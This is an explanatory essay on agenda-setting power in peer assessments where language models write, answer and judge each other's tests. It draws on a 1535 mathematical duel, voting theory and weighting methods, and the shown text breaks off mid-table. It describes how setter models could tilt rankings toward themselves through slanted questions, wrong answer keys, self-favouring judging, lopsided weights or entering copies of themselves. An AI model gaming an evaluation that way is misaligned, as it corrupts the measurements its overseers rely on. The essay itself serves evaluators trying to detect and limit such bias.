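# Agenda-setting power when AI agents choose the criteria for evaluating each other

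## Who sets the questions, the rubric and the weights when AI agents assess one another

In peer assessment, the AI agents being compared also write the test, mark it, or both. Most are large language models (LLMs), programs trained on text that answer questions and carry out tasks in words or code. A setter chooses the questions, the answer key (the answers recorded as correct), the rubric (the written criteria for scoring) or the weights. An answerer produces the work to be scored, and a judge, which can be an agent or another program, scores it. One model often holds all three roles in the same run, and so competes under criteria it helped to choose. How far it can shape the ranking depends on which choices the organisers leave to the agents.

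### The contest of 1535

Sixteenth-century Italian mathematicians assessed each other in much this way. Early in 1535 the Venetian arithmetician Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, a self-taught teacher of mathematics. Each man wrote thirty problems for the other and left them sealed with a notary, and whoever solved more within forty or fifty days would win. The loser owed a tavern dinner for each problem he failed, according to History News Network's *A Mathematical Duel in 16th Century Venice (Excerpt)*, though pupils and teaching posts also depended on such contests. In Tartaglia's account, reprinted in MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan*, the two had agreed that the problems would be "each of a different kind".

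Fior's questions all reduced to cubic equations of the form x³ + px = q, for which his teacher, Scipione del Ferro, had told him a secret rule. *Sidelights on the Cardan-Tartaglia Controversy* (Nordgaard, 1938) sets out the thirty questions, which look varied. In one, a jeweller pays 2,000 ducats for a diamond and a ruby, and the ruby's price is the cube root of the diamond's. If the ruby's price is x, the problem becomes x³ + x = 2,000. The lists were sealed, so Tartaglia could not object to the lack of variety beforehand.

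The plan failed because Tartaglia worked out the rule himself on 12 February. *How Tartaglia Solved the Cubic Equation* (Katscher, 2011) puts this eight days before the deadline. Tartaglia said that he then solved all thirty of Fior's problems in two hours and that Fior solved none of his. The claim about Fior deserves some doubt. MacTutor's *Niccolò Tartaglia* says more mildly that Fior "made little headway". Only four of Tartaglia's questions survive, and the third (a number plus four times its cube root makes thirteen) is of exactly the type Fior knew. It differs from Fior's ninth question only in the total, which was seventeen in Fior's version.

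Tartaglia boasted of the variety of his list, but Nordgaard holds that most of it led to a different cubic, x³ + px² = q, which Tartaglia could solve and Fior could not. By custom, nobody was supposed to set a problem that he could not solve himself. This rule excludes impossible questions but still allows questions that favor the person setting them.

### One assessment from start to finish

Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) based *MathDuels* on the Venetian contest, with 19 language models as the contestants. The organisers chose six broad areas of mathematics and had each model write 30 problems, five per area. Each model could choose its own topics within an area. Discrete mathematics, for instance, covers combinatorics, graph theory, logic and algorithms, so a model that is strong in combinatorics and weak in logic could write all five of its problems on combinatorics.

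To write a question, the model first writes itself a prompt about what would make a problem hard, then writes a problem from that prompt, then rewrites the problem to make it harder. In their instructions to the model, the organisers describe a competition and ask for difficult problems, but let it choose the content, style and strategy.

The setter also supplies the answer key, a single mathematical expression. This is potentially its largest power, since a wrong key, whether accidental or deliberate, turns correct answers into failures. Xu and colleagues therefore added a verifier, another model that reads the problem, the key and the answerers' reasoning. It runs only when at least one answerer disagrees with the key, so a key that every answerer agrees with goes unchecked. The verifier can throw out the problem as ill-posed or replace the key with an answer it judges correct. It threw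 out 11 of the 570 problems.

The verifier, GPT-5.4, was also a contestant. To see whether that mattered, the organisers repeated the filtering of 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the two models agreed on 97.5% of the decisions to keep or drop a problem. This makes it unlikely that a quirk of one model distorted the filtering, but it is weaker evidence against errors that the two share. Gemini was also a contestant, and the two models took the top two places.

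Each model then attempts every problem except its own. Under this rule, called own-set exclusion, an agent's results on questions it set do not count toward its own score, so it gains nothing directly from knowing the answers. A program judges each answer by testing whether it is mathematically equivalent to the key. In the final ranking, half of a model's score comes from solving problems and half from the average difficulty of the problems it wrote, a split chosen by the organisers. A setter can influence its own total through the difficulty half, which rises when rivals fail its problems.

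Organisers differ in which choices they leave open. *AutoBench* (Loi, Muià and colleagues, 2025) and *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) each ran twelve models on questions that include open-ended writing, which no program can check.

| Step | AutoBench | Agents-as-Peers |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Organisers draw one of ten topics and a difficulty level at random | Organisers fix five categories; each setter decides its own mix |
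| Questions | One model, drawn at random, writes each task | Every model writes 35 |
| Answer key | None | None |
| Filter | All models rate the task; it needs a high enough mean and median | None; duplicates stay in |
| Answering | All models, including the setter | All models, including the setter |
| Judging | All models, including on their own answers | All models; self-ratings do not count |
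| Weighting | Judges with higher scores so far get more say | Every judge counts equally |

Small differences in these rules change who has power over the evaluation. Margalit and colleagues set no quota per category, so some models wrote as few as five questions in one category and more in others. They also kept duplicates, so a question that several models wrote counted several times. The 420 questions contained 346 distinct tasks, with the most repetition in reasoning and logic, so the models' overlapping questions gave stock puzzles extra weight that no single model had set.

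When there is no answer key, the judges decide which answers are correct, rather than whoever set the questions. Both assessments use LLM judges, language models that score an answer according to instructions in a prompt. In Agents-as-Peers, the organisers wrote the rubric, which scores answers from 1 to 10 and ranks correctness and faithfulness above completeness, clarity and usefulness. An agent that wrote the rubric could change that order and so change which kind of answer wins.

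LLM judges are also prone to self-preference, the tendency to score their own output, or that of their model family, higher than it deserves. Margalit and colleagues compared the score each model gave its own answers with the average its peers gave the same answers, and most models scored themselves higher. Part of that gap may be general leniency, since a judge that scores every model generously will also do so for itself. Better evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a benchmark with known correct answers, where peers' scores followed actual accuracy closely (a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect) and models' scores for themselves much less so (0.54). AutoBench counts self-ratings, and a judge's weight grows with its score, so a model that overrates itself gains some points and, as a result, some weight. With twelve judges of similar weight, each holds about a twelfth of the vote, so any one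 judge has only a small effect.

### Turning results into ratings

Two rating models recur in this field. Elo, which comes from chess, rates players from the results of matches. If A and B are the ratings of two players, then

probability that the first beats the second = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

Players with equal ratings have even odds of winning, while a lead of 100 points gives a player about a 64% chance and a lead of 400 gives about 91%. Only the differences between ratings matter, so evaluators fix one player's rating at a round number and fit the others relative to it. *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) rated 18 language models this way after a tournament in which pairs of models set each other programming puzzles. A match result does not record how a model won, so a win through well-aimed questions raises its rating as much as a win through good answers.

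The Rasch model, from educational testing, gives each answerer an ability s and each question a difficulty d, on one scale:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(d − s)).

An answerer whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one more unit of ability raises that to about 73%. Xu and colleagues fitted all the abilities and difficulties together, so a model loses little by failing a question that nearly everyone failed. The formula has a gap when used to judge question setters, because it assigns each question the same difficulty for every answerer. If a question happens to suit one answerer, the fit attributes the success to ability.

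### Why evaluators let models set the questions

Fixed benchmarks become less useful over time. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models score near its observed ceiling and too close together for a statistical test to separate them. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 language benchmarks they examined. Developers have begun to drop saturated tests. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which several models had scored above 90%.

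Questions also leak into training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) advised against using the benchmark, a popular test of software engineering, citing this contamination and faulty marking. OpenAI audited the problems that models most often failed, about 28% of the set, and found that at least 59% of the audited problems had tests that rejected working solutions, so faulty answer keys are evidently not limited to tests set by AI.

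Keeping questions secret to prevent leaks may not stop a benchmark from becoming saturated. Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks about as saturated as public ones, though the finding is tentative because they had only four private ones to compare. Age and size predicted saturation more reliably, which is a reason to keep adding new questions, but paying experts to write them is expensive. Henniger and Poesia put the cost of their whole tournament at about $2,400, while the prize pool for questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level problems, was $500,000. The tournament's ranking also resembled those from five established benchmarks, with rank correlations between 0.69 and 0.84.

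Despite the saving, benchmarks made without expert curation may saturate sooner. In the saturation study, expert-curated benchmarks took longer to saturate than others of similar age, but the fully synthetic ones were too new to judge.

### Three ways a setter can come out ahead

A model that ranks first in an assessment it helped to set may simply be the best agent. Henniger and Poesia found that the models that solved the most puzzles also tended to write the puzzles that others failed (a rank correlation of 0.81), so an evaluator should expect a strong model to do well in both roles even without favouritism.

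Its questions may instead lean toward its own strengths unintentionally. Models tend to favor certain topics when they write questions. In the same tournament, only Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote puzzles in lambda calculus, a formal system for describing computation, and GPT-5.5 wrote all 28 puzzles on elliptic-curve cryptography, though nobody had asked for either topic. Such a habit helps a model only if the model is better at the topic than its rivals, which cannot be determined from the topic counts alone. The habits also did not visibly help models from the same developer, since solvers did no better on those models' puzzles than on others.

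The setter may also steer on purpose, as Fior did. Intent is hard to infer from a list of questions, particularly in a contest that rewards hard ones. The strongest setters favoured puzzles built on ciphers and hash functions (which scramble data in ways that are hard to reverse), and these were among the puzzles that other models failed most often. That choice could have been a matter of taste or a tactic. The evidence of intent is unusually good in Fior's case, because he had agreed to thirty different kinds of problem but wrote thirty that all needed the one secret rule he knew.

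An agent's results on questions set by other agents help show whether it is better or just favoured. Tartaglia's claim to be the better mathematician rests on his results on the thirty problems Fior wrote, since any bias in them would have hurt him. Fior's failure on Tartaglia's problems is weaker evidence if Nordgaard is right about what they contained. The same comparison underlies home advantage, which is how much better an agent scores on criteria it set than its ability and their difficulty predict. Home advantage can come from habit as easily as from design. To distinguish the two, an evaluator needs to know what the setter was told about the stakes and whether its questions change when the stakes do.

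## What voting theory says about the power to set the agenda

Fior could decide which problems Tartaglia faced but not how he answered them. Similarly, a committee chair may decide what members vote on, and in what order, but cannot cast their votes. Political scientists and economists call this power agenda control. In their models, a person or body, such as a chair or a school board, sets the agenda, and the voters have preferences among the options. Agents that answer test questions have abilities instead of preferences, so the results apply only partly to scoring.

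### A cycle among three voters

Suppose three people must choose one of three options by majority vote. From best to worst, Ann ranks them x, y, z; Ben ranks them y, z, x; and Cara ranks them z, x, y. Ann and Cara prefer x to y, Ann and Ben prefer y to z, and Ben and Cara prefer z to x. Each option therefore loses to one of the others by two votes to one, a pattern called a voting cycle.

Committees often settle such questions by the amendment procedure, in which members vote between two options and then between the winner and the next option. If members vote sincerely, meaning for whichever of the two options they prefer, a chair who wants x can get it by opening with y against z. Ann and Ben vote for y, which eliminates z, the only option that beats x. In the second vote, x defeats y.

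Members who know one another's preferences can anticipate this and vote accordingly, which theorists call sophisticated voting. In the last vote x would beat y but lose to z, so the opening vote between y and z decides whether the committee ends up with x or z. Ben likes y best, but a win for y in the opening vote would lead to x, which he likes least, so he votes for z. Cara also votes for z, and z wins both votes.

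If voters are sophisticated, the chair can get x by putting x against z first and then the winner against y. Since z would lose to y in the second vote, the first vote is effectively a choice between x and y. Cara prefers z to x, but she votes for x because if z won, y, her last choice, would win the second vote.

| First vote | The winner then meets | Sincere voters end with | Sophisticated voters end with |
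|---|---|---|---|
| y against z | x | x | z |
| x against z | y | y | x |
| x against y | z | z | y |

A chair who controls the order can therefore get any of the three options, but she has to know whether the members look ahead. If they do and she opens with y against z, she gets z, which beats the option she wanted. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, use the same reversal of order to steer committees that choose among infinitely many options.

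An option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote is called a Condorcet winner. Anesi and Yu (2025) note in *No Way Out* that it wins under any agenda procedure, so a chair who wants a different result has to keep it off the ballot.

### From any point to any other

Many decisions involve quantities that vary by degrees, such as the amounts to spend on roads and on schools. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, describes the usual way to model them. Each option is a point in space, each voter has an ideal point, and voters prefer whichever option is closer to their ideal. If the options differ in only one respect and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's ideal point is a Condorcet winner and cycles cannot occur. With two or more dimensions, there is almost never an unbeaten point, so cycles are not rare.

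McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that if every point loses to some other point by majority vote, the cycle covers the whole space. A chain of proposals then leads from any point to any other, with each proposal beating the one before it by a majority. A setter can therefore lead the committee from any starting point to any outcome, under conditions that Feld and colleagues list. She must know every voter's preferences and be free to make as many proposals as she likes, in any order, however much they differ from one another. The voters must vote sincerely and act on even the slightest preference.

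That first proof assumed that voters care only about how far an outcome is from their ideal point. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended it to almost any continuous preferences, as long as no two voters' preferences coincide locally. The chain can even end at a point that everybody likes less than another available point.

A small example shows how a majority can vote its way to such a place. Three people live at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each 2 km from its centre, and vote on where to build a library. Each wants it close to home, and the current plan puts it at the centre. The setter proposes moving it across one side of the triangle, to a few metres short of the centre's mirror image. At the exact mirror image, the two people at the ends of that side would be as far from the library as before. Stopping short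 brings it slightly closer to both of them, so they vote yes and outvote the third person, who ends up nearly 4 km away.

The library now lies almost 2 km from the centre. The setter mirrors it again, across the line through the farthest side of the triangle, again bringing it a few metres closer to two people. Over the first five votes, its distance from the centre grows to about 2, 3.5, 5.3, 6.9 and 8.7 km. Everyone started 2 km from the library, and now even the nearest person is more than 7 km away, although two out of three people approved every move.

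Once the library is far from the centre, the setter can move it almost anywhere. A point beats any other point that is sufficiently farther from the middle of the electorate, and in this example 2 km farther is enough. A sixth vote could therefore bring the library from 8.7 km back to any spot within 6 km of the centre. The setter can get from any point to any other by moving the library out and back in this way.

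The example also shows why the theorem overstates what a setter can do in practice. Feld and colleagues measured the difficulty with a construct called the yolk. A median line has no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side of it, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. In the library example it is the circle inscribed in the triangle, with a radius of 1 km. If the yolk has radius r and the current option lies at distance d from its centre, then after k votes

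distance of the outcome from the centre ≤ d + 2kr.

If the yolk is a single point, the setter cannot move the outcome away from the centre. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small, relative to the spread of opinion, when there are many voters. A setter who wanted an extreme outcome would then need an impractically long agenda whose proposals swing wildly from side to side. But she can reach any point closer to the centre than the current one in at most two votes.

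A rule against large changes restricts the agenda setter further. Feld and colleagues considered a case with a yolk of radius 1 and a rule that no proposal may differ from the current option by more than 6. At a distance of 10 from the centre, the setter can move outward less than a third as far per vote as she could without the rule, and at a distance of 30, only a tenth as far.

### Take it or leave it

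Many agenda setters can make only one proposal. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled a public body that proposes a budget for voters to accept or reject. If voters reject it, the law imposes a fallback, the status quo, which the setter does not control. Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the setter wants the largest budget that will pass.

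Suppose a school superintendent wants a budget of 100, the median voter wants 40, and each voter judges a budget only by its distance above or below their own ideal. If voters reject the superintendent's proposal, the budget is 0, which is 40 away from the median voter's ideal. A budget of 80 is equally far away, so the median voter accepts it (assuming indifferent voters vote yes), as does everyone who wants more than 40. The superintendent therefore gets 80, twice what the median voter wants.

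If the fallback is 30 instead, rejection leaves the median voter only 10 short, and the superintendent can get no more than 50. In general, with a median ideal m and a status quo q below it, the highest budget that can pass is

2m − q,

or the setter's own ideal if that is lower. With a status quo between 40 and 100 no increase can pass, and the superintendent does best to leave things alone.

A budget of 40 is a Condorcet winner and would beat both 0 and 80, but the voters never get to choose it. The superintendent's power comes from controlling what is on the ballot, not from a voting cycle, and it disappears if rivals can make their own proposals. It also grows as the fallback gets worse. Voters may therefore be better off if the setter can levy some tax without asking them, because a refusal then no longer means closing the schools. Romer and Rosenthal warned for the same reason that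 zero-base budgeting, under which programmes lose their funding unless legislators renew it, could raise spending on programmes that a majority would hate to lose.

Romer and Rosenthal also proposed a test using Oregon school districts, where boards needed voters' approval only for spending above a legal limit. The limit was based on what each district spent around 1916 and rose by 6% a year. If the median voter gets what he wants, the limit should not affect spending. On their account, districts with a low limit should spend more, other things being equal, because their voters face a worse fallback.

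An agenda setter who knows only the median voter's ideal can misjudge what will pass, because the median voter is not always the one whose approval limits what the setter can propose. In an example about replacing a bridge, Romer and Rosenthal gave three voters less regular preferences, and the voter who set that limit changed several times as the quality of the old bridge improved.

Longer agendas can reduce to the same single choice. Feld and colleagues point out that under Anglo-American parliamentary procedure, the status quo normally enters the voting last. The proposal that survives the earlier votes must then beat it, so the setter can do no better than pick her favourite among the options that beat the status quo.

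### When voters can see the whole agenda

Suppose the status quo enters first, but the setter must announce all her proposals before voting begins. Sophisticated voters can then work backward from the last vote, as Ben and Cara did. To replace the status quo z with an option w that does not beat it directly, the setter needs a stepping stone, an option that beats z and loses to w. If z beats w, and everything that beats z also beats w, there is no stepping stone, and theorists say that z covers w. Shepsle and Weingast proved in 1984 that with a fixed agenda and sophisticated voters, a setter cannot obtain anything the status quo covers.

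The uncovered set consists of the options that no other option covers. In Ann, Ben and Cara's cycle it contains all three options, which is why the chair could still get x from voters who looked ahead. The restriction can be severe in spatial problems, where Feld and colleagues show that the outcome can lie at most four yolk radii farther from the centre than the status quo, however many proposals the setter announces.

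Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, questioned the assumption that the agenda is fixed in advance. Real chairs often decide what to propose next after seeing how the last vote went. This gives them flexibility, but they also cannot commit to a proposal that they will no longer want to make when the time comes. It is not obvious which effect is larger.

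The paper's example has four policies and three rounds, and the starting policy is z. In each round, the setter proposes a policy and a majority decides whether it replaces the current one. The policy standing after the last round takes effect.

| | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Setter | w, x, y, z |
| Voter 1 | z, w, x, y |
| Voter 2 | x, y, z, w |
| Voter 3 | y, z, w, x |

All three voters prefer z to w. The status quo z covers w, because y is the only alternative that beats z, and y also beats w. With a fixed agenda, the setter could therefore get no better than x.

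If the setter chooses her proposals as she goes, she gets w. In the last round she will propose the policy she likes best among those that beat the current one, which is y if the current policy is z, x if it is y, and w if it is x. Voters can work back from there. With two rounds left, a current policy of y leads to w and a current policy of z leads to x. So when the setter proposes y in the first round, voters know that approving it leads to w and rejecting it leads to x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so y passes. She then proposes x and finally w, and the same two voters approve both for the same reason.

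The voters would all be happier with z, but rejecting y in the first round keeps z only for the time being, and everyone knows that a majority will abandon it later. Voter 3 would then end up with x, her worst outcome, so she helps to pass a series of proposals that ends with w, her second worst.

Ali and colleagues call a decision manipulable if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another policy that both she and a majority strictly prefer. In the example, the setter and a majority both prefer y to z, x to y, and w to x. Suppose there are finitely many policies, nobody is indifferent between any two, and the number of rounds is at least one less than the number of policies. Ali and colleagues proved that the setter then gets her favourite policy in every equilibrium, wherever the voting starts, if the decision is manipulable, and that otherwise she fails from at least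 some starting points. If a majority had preferred x to w, for instance, the setter could not have moved the outcome beyond x, because the voters would have accepted nothing that she liked better.

The superintendent's problem is not manipulable. At a budget of 60 she wants more and a majority wants less, so no change suits both. In the example with a fallback of 0, further rounds would not get her more than 80. With three or more dimensions, if everyone judges policies by their distance from an ideal point, nearly every arrangement of ideal points is manipulable, even one where the voters broadly agree with each other and the setter wants something far away. McKelvey's cycles can occur in two dimensions, but this result fails there whenever the setter's ideal lies outside the area that the voters' ideals span.

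Adding money to a decision also makes it open to manipulation. Suppose three voters hold $30 each. The setter makes three proposals, each of which can divide the $90 in any way, and the last proposal is final.

| After the vote | Voter A | Voter B | Voter C | Setter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $30.00 | $30.00 | $30.00 | $0.00 |
| Round 1 | $0.00 | $30.01 | $30.01 | $29.98 |
| Round 2 | $0.01 | $30.02 | $0.00 | $59.97 |
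| Round 3 | $0.02 | $0.00 | $0.01 | $89.97 |

Each division leaves two voters a cent or two better off than the one before, so short-sighted voters pass all three. Looking ahead does not protect them. Suppose they expect the setter to pick her targets in the same order even if they reject the first proposal. After a rejection, she would take the same steps one round later and finish at the division shown for round 2. Voters A and C would each end up a cent poorer than if they had accepted, so both vote yes in the first round, even though the proposal takes $30 from A.

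An agenda setter can therefore gain by attaching transfers or an unrelated issue to a question on which she would otherwise be constrained. Ali and colleagues found that this works even when she already has what she wants on the added issue.

Her power also depends on a deadline. In the example with four policies and no final round, the setter gets only y. If x passed, she would always go on to replace it with w, so the majority that prefers y to w refuses to move from y. A setter does at least as well with several rounds as with one, and at least as well with one round as with an endless process, so she has a motive to invent a deadline where none exists.

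These results are consistent with the limit of two yolk radii per vote, because in equilibrium the setter gets what she would reach by taking one step per round, with each policy beating the last. If the yolk is small, she needs many rounds to move far from the centre, so a committee that allows only a few can still keep her near it. Voters in the model also have no way to organise. Ali and colleagues leave open how far a bloc that agreed to vote together could reduce her power. In the four-policy example, though, three voters who could commit to rejecting every proposal would keep z, which they all prefer to w.

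### Voting on one issue at a time

Institutions can also restrict the setter by limiting which proposals are allowed. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, answered McKelvey by having the committee vote on one dimension at a time. Within a single dimension, no proposal beats the median voter's ideal, so each vote has a stable result, and together these results determine the outcome. Theorists call this outcome a structure-induced equilibrium because it is stable only under rules that prevent votes on the proposals that would defeat it.

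In the library example, the committee could vote first on how far east or west to build and then on how far north or south. If one person is at the northern corner of the triangle and the other two are at the southern corners, the median position from east to west is in line with the centre, and the median from north to south is 1 km south of it. The library therefore goes to the middle of the southern side. Each person's best position on one axis does not depend on the other, so the order of the two votes makes no difference and a setter who controls only the order no longer has any influence.

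She keeps this power if she can choose the axes. If the committee votes along axes turned by 120 degrees, the same procedure puts the library in the middle of a different side. The rule restrains her only if someone else decides how to divide the question or custom has already settled it. The result also depends on voters being able to judge each issue separately. If the best amount to spend on a school depends on how much is spent on the road leading to it, the order of the votes can matter again.

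### How committees behave

Plott and Levine came to the subject of *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) through a flying club they both belonged to. At a single meeting, the club had to decide by majority vote how many aircraft to keep and which kinds. Earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members disagreed strongly about those. Even 300 fleets make nearly 45,000 pairs, so the members could not compare every pair, and somebody had to decide which ones they would compare. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda.

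They concluded from their research, which included experiments with committees, that within some range of circumstances a person can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They did not claim to know how wide that range was or exactly why the influence worked. Their result supports the idea that agendas matter, but it is much weaker than McKelvey's theorem, under which a setter can reach any outcome.

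Committees in other majority-voting experiments behaved more predictably than the theorem might suggest. Fiorina and Plott (1978), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, gave committee members fairly fixed preferences and compared their decisions with the predictions of many theories. When there was an unbeaten option, it predicted the results best. When there was none, the outcomes still scattered less widely than some theories implied. This fits Feld and colleagues' argument that majority rule pulls outcomes toward the centre, but it does not show what a determined agenda setter with full control could achieve.

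*Agenda Setting and Reciprocal Vote Trading* (Fischbacher and Schudy, 2013) tested whether voters punish a chair who abuses the agenda, using 225 students in committees of three. Each committee voted on three bills, one after the other. Every bill gave one member 6 points and took 2 points from each of the other two, so selfish members would reject all three, although passing all three would leave everyone 2 points ahead. Members could vote for a colleague's bill in the hope of a favour in return. In some sessions a chair chose the order of the bills, and in others a computer drew it at random.

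Earlier bills passed more often than later ones, whether or not a chair had chosen the order. Members could support an early bill in the hope that its sponsor would later vote for theirs, but the sponsor of the last bill had to rely on gratitude for votes already given. Most chairs exploited this. Members hurt by the order voted less often for the chair's bill only when the ballot was secret, and even then the drop was too small to make chairs stop. When members could see each other's votes, they could trade votes more easily, and chairs gained the most from manipulating the order.

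In this setting, reciprocity gave the chair a power that she would not have had among selfish voters, for whom the order makes no difference. In the published version, *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy attribute the weak punishment to the chairs' behaviour, since chairs returned support more often than other members did. The experiment mixed the groups anonymously in every round, so nobody could carry a reputation or a grudge from one round to the next. Members of a standing committee, who know they will meet again, might punish their chair more severely.

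## How a choice of tasks or weights can decide which agent ranks first

Voting theory can describe an assessment if each task counts as a voter and each agent as a candidate. A task's vote is its ranking of the agents from highest score to lowest, and a rule such as averaging combines these votes into a final ranking. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with a pentathlon of archery, basketball, cycling, synchronised swimming and tennis. Each event produces a ranking of the contestants, even though it would make no sense to add cycling times to baskets.

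Under this mapping, a setter who chooses the tasks resembles an official who decides who may vote more than a chair who orders the votes. Task order normally doesn't affect an average, so McKelvey's long chains of proposals have no direct counterpart. Weights correspond to the number of votes each voter holds.

Legislators can also reject a chair's proposal, whereas in most assessments nobody votes on the setter's tasks. (AutoBench is a partial exception, because the models rate each task before it is included.) Assessments also lack a status quo to fall back on, like the one that limited the superintendent's budget in Romer and Rosenthal's model. And a setter often competes under its own criteria, while the superintendent was not a candidate in the vote. These differences favour the setter, but it has to guess how its rivals will do on tasks they have not yet tried, whereas a chair may know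 how the members will vote.

### Weights that pick the winner

Suppose three agents take a test of coding and writing. A scores 90 for coding and 50 for writing, B scores 50 and 90, and C scores 75 on both. If coding has weight w and writing has weight 1 − w, their totals are

A: 50 + 40w  
B: 90 − 40w  
C: 75

Agent A wins if the weight on coding is above 0.625, B wins if it is below 0.375, and C wins in between. Whoever sets the weights can therefore make any of the three win.

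A setter can also change how much a task counts without changing its official weight, because a task affects the overall ranking only to the extent that the agents' scores on it differ. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) used this fact to test how fragile rankings are. If random answers replace part of a task's answer key, the agents should keep their order on that task, but the gaps between their scores shrink. In the example, C wins with equal weights. Replacing half of the coding answer key with random answers would halve the gaps in coding scores. This has the same effect as cutting coding's weight from a half to a third, so B would win.

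Zhang and Hardt searched for the mix of noise that would disturb each of seven benchmarks most. On OpenLLM, a leaderboard of openly available models, they could move a model by 86% of the length of the ranking. Even when they left at least half of every task's labels intact, they could move one by 45%. An evaluator should therefore look at the spread of scores on each task as well as the stated weights, since a task on which every agent scores the same has no effect on the order.

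Some agents can't rank first under any weights. If C scored only 65 on both criteria, it would always lose, because the better of A and B scores at least 70 whatever the weights. One way to see this is to imagine an entrant that tosses a coin before each question and submits either A's answer or B's. It would average 70 for coding and 70 for writing, beating C on both.

The same reasoning shows more generally that some set of weights puts an agent first, or joint first, unless a mixture of the other agents beats it on every criterion. Such a mixture has a higher total than the agent under any weights. That total is an average of its members' totals, so at least one member must also be ahead of the agent. Conversely, if no mixture beats the agent on every criterion, the minimax theorem of game theory implies that there are weights under which no single rival beats it.

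An agent that leads on any one criterion always passes this test, because the setter can put all the weight on that criterion. A setter that is allowed to add criteria therefore needs to find only one on which it is best, as Fior thought he had.

### Letting every agent choose its own weights

If nobody can agree on the weights, an evaluator might let each agent use the ones that suit it best. This is the idea behind data envelopment analysis (DEA), which Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes introduced in *Measuring the Efficiency of Decision Making Units* (1978) to compare public programmes with several inputs and outputs. Each unit, such as a school, receives the score

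efficiency = weighted sum of outputs / weighted sum of inputs

under the weights that make its own score highest, provided that no unit scores above 1 with the same weights. For test results without inputs, an agent's efficiency is its total divided by the best total under the same weights.

In the example, A, B and C all reach 100%, so DEA cannot rank them. It does identify agents that no weights can put first, such as a version of C with 65 on both criteria, which could reach only 93%.

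Sexton and colleagues proposed in 1986 that each unit's weights should also apply to its peers, as Appa, Argyris and Williams (2006), in *A methodology for cross-evaluation in DEA*, recount. Doyle and Green (1994), in *Efficiency and cross-efficiency in DEA*, describe the resulting scores, called cross-efficiencies, as peer appraisal in place of self-appraisal. A simple version for the three agents uses their raw totals:

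| Who chooses the weights | Weight on coding | A's total | B's total | C's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 90 | 50 | 75 |
| B | 0 | 50 | 90 | 75 |
| C | 0.5 | 70 | 70 | 75 |
| Average | | 70 | 70 | 75 |

C ranks first because A and B each choose weights that lower the other's score. This result also depends on C choosing sensible weights. C scores 75 under any weights, so it has no obvious reason to prefer equal ones. If it put more than 0.875 of the weight on coding, A's average would rise above 75 and C would lose. Leaving each agent's appraisal of itself out of the average prevents this, because neither A nor B could then average more than 70.

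On the DEA scale, A also has a choice, because it scores 100% with any coding weight of 0.625 or more. Doyle and Green describe two ways to settle such ties. In the aggressive version, each unit picks, from its best weights, those that give its peers the lowest scores, and in the benevolent version it picks those that give them the highest. A's aggressive choice is to count only coding, which gives B 56% and C 83%. Its benevolent choice is a coding weight of 0.625, which gives B 87% and C 100%.

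A gets 100% from itself either way, so it can lower its rivals' scores without lowering its own. If all three agents are benevolent and C uses equal weights, C averages 100%, and A and B each average 93%. If only A becomes aggressive, C falls to 94% and B to 83%, while A stays at 93%. An evaluator can check how much the scores depend on this choice by computing both versions, as the software in *Conventional and Fuzzy Data Envelopment Analysis with deaR* (2025) does.

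Appa and colleagues object that aggressive weights are often lopsided, because a specialist makes its peers look worst by ignoring whatever it does badly itself. Doyle and Green's maverick index helps to detect this:

maverick index = (own best score − average score) / average score

When every agent uses aggressive weights, A and B each have an index of about 0.21, and C has an index of about 0.13. A high value suggests that an agent is a specialist rather than a cheat. Appa and colleagues warn that the index can mislead when many units share the same speciality.

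Anyone who can enter several versions of an agent can also manipulate cross-efficiency. In the simple version, three copies of A would all favour coding and raise A's average to 78, ahead of C's 75. If the evaluator ignores self-appraisals, four copies are enough, so it has to leave out appraisals from an agent's whole family. As another remedy, Appa and colleagues list every set of weights that defines an edge of the best attainable performance and count each set once, however many agents favour it. The example has four such sets, with coding weights of 0, 0.375, 0.625 and 1, and averaging over them puts C ahead by 92% to 86%. Copies of A would add nothing to the list. But Appa and colleagues also discard weights that look unrealistic, and whoever decides which ones to discard regains some of the setter's power.

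### Why a duplicated task shifts the ranking

Repeating a task has the same effect as raising its weight. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three new agents, where a fourth task is almost a copy of the third.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average of three | Near-copy of task 3 | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 | 77 | 83.75 |
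| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 84.75 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 | 98 | 87.5 |

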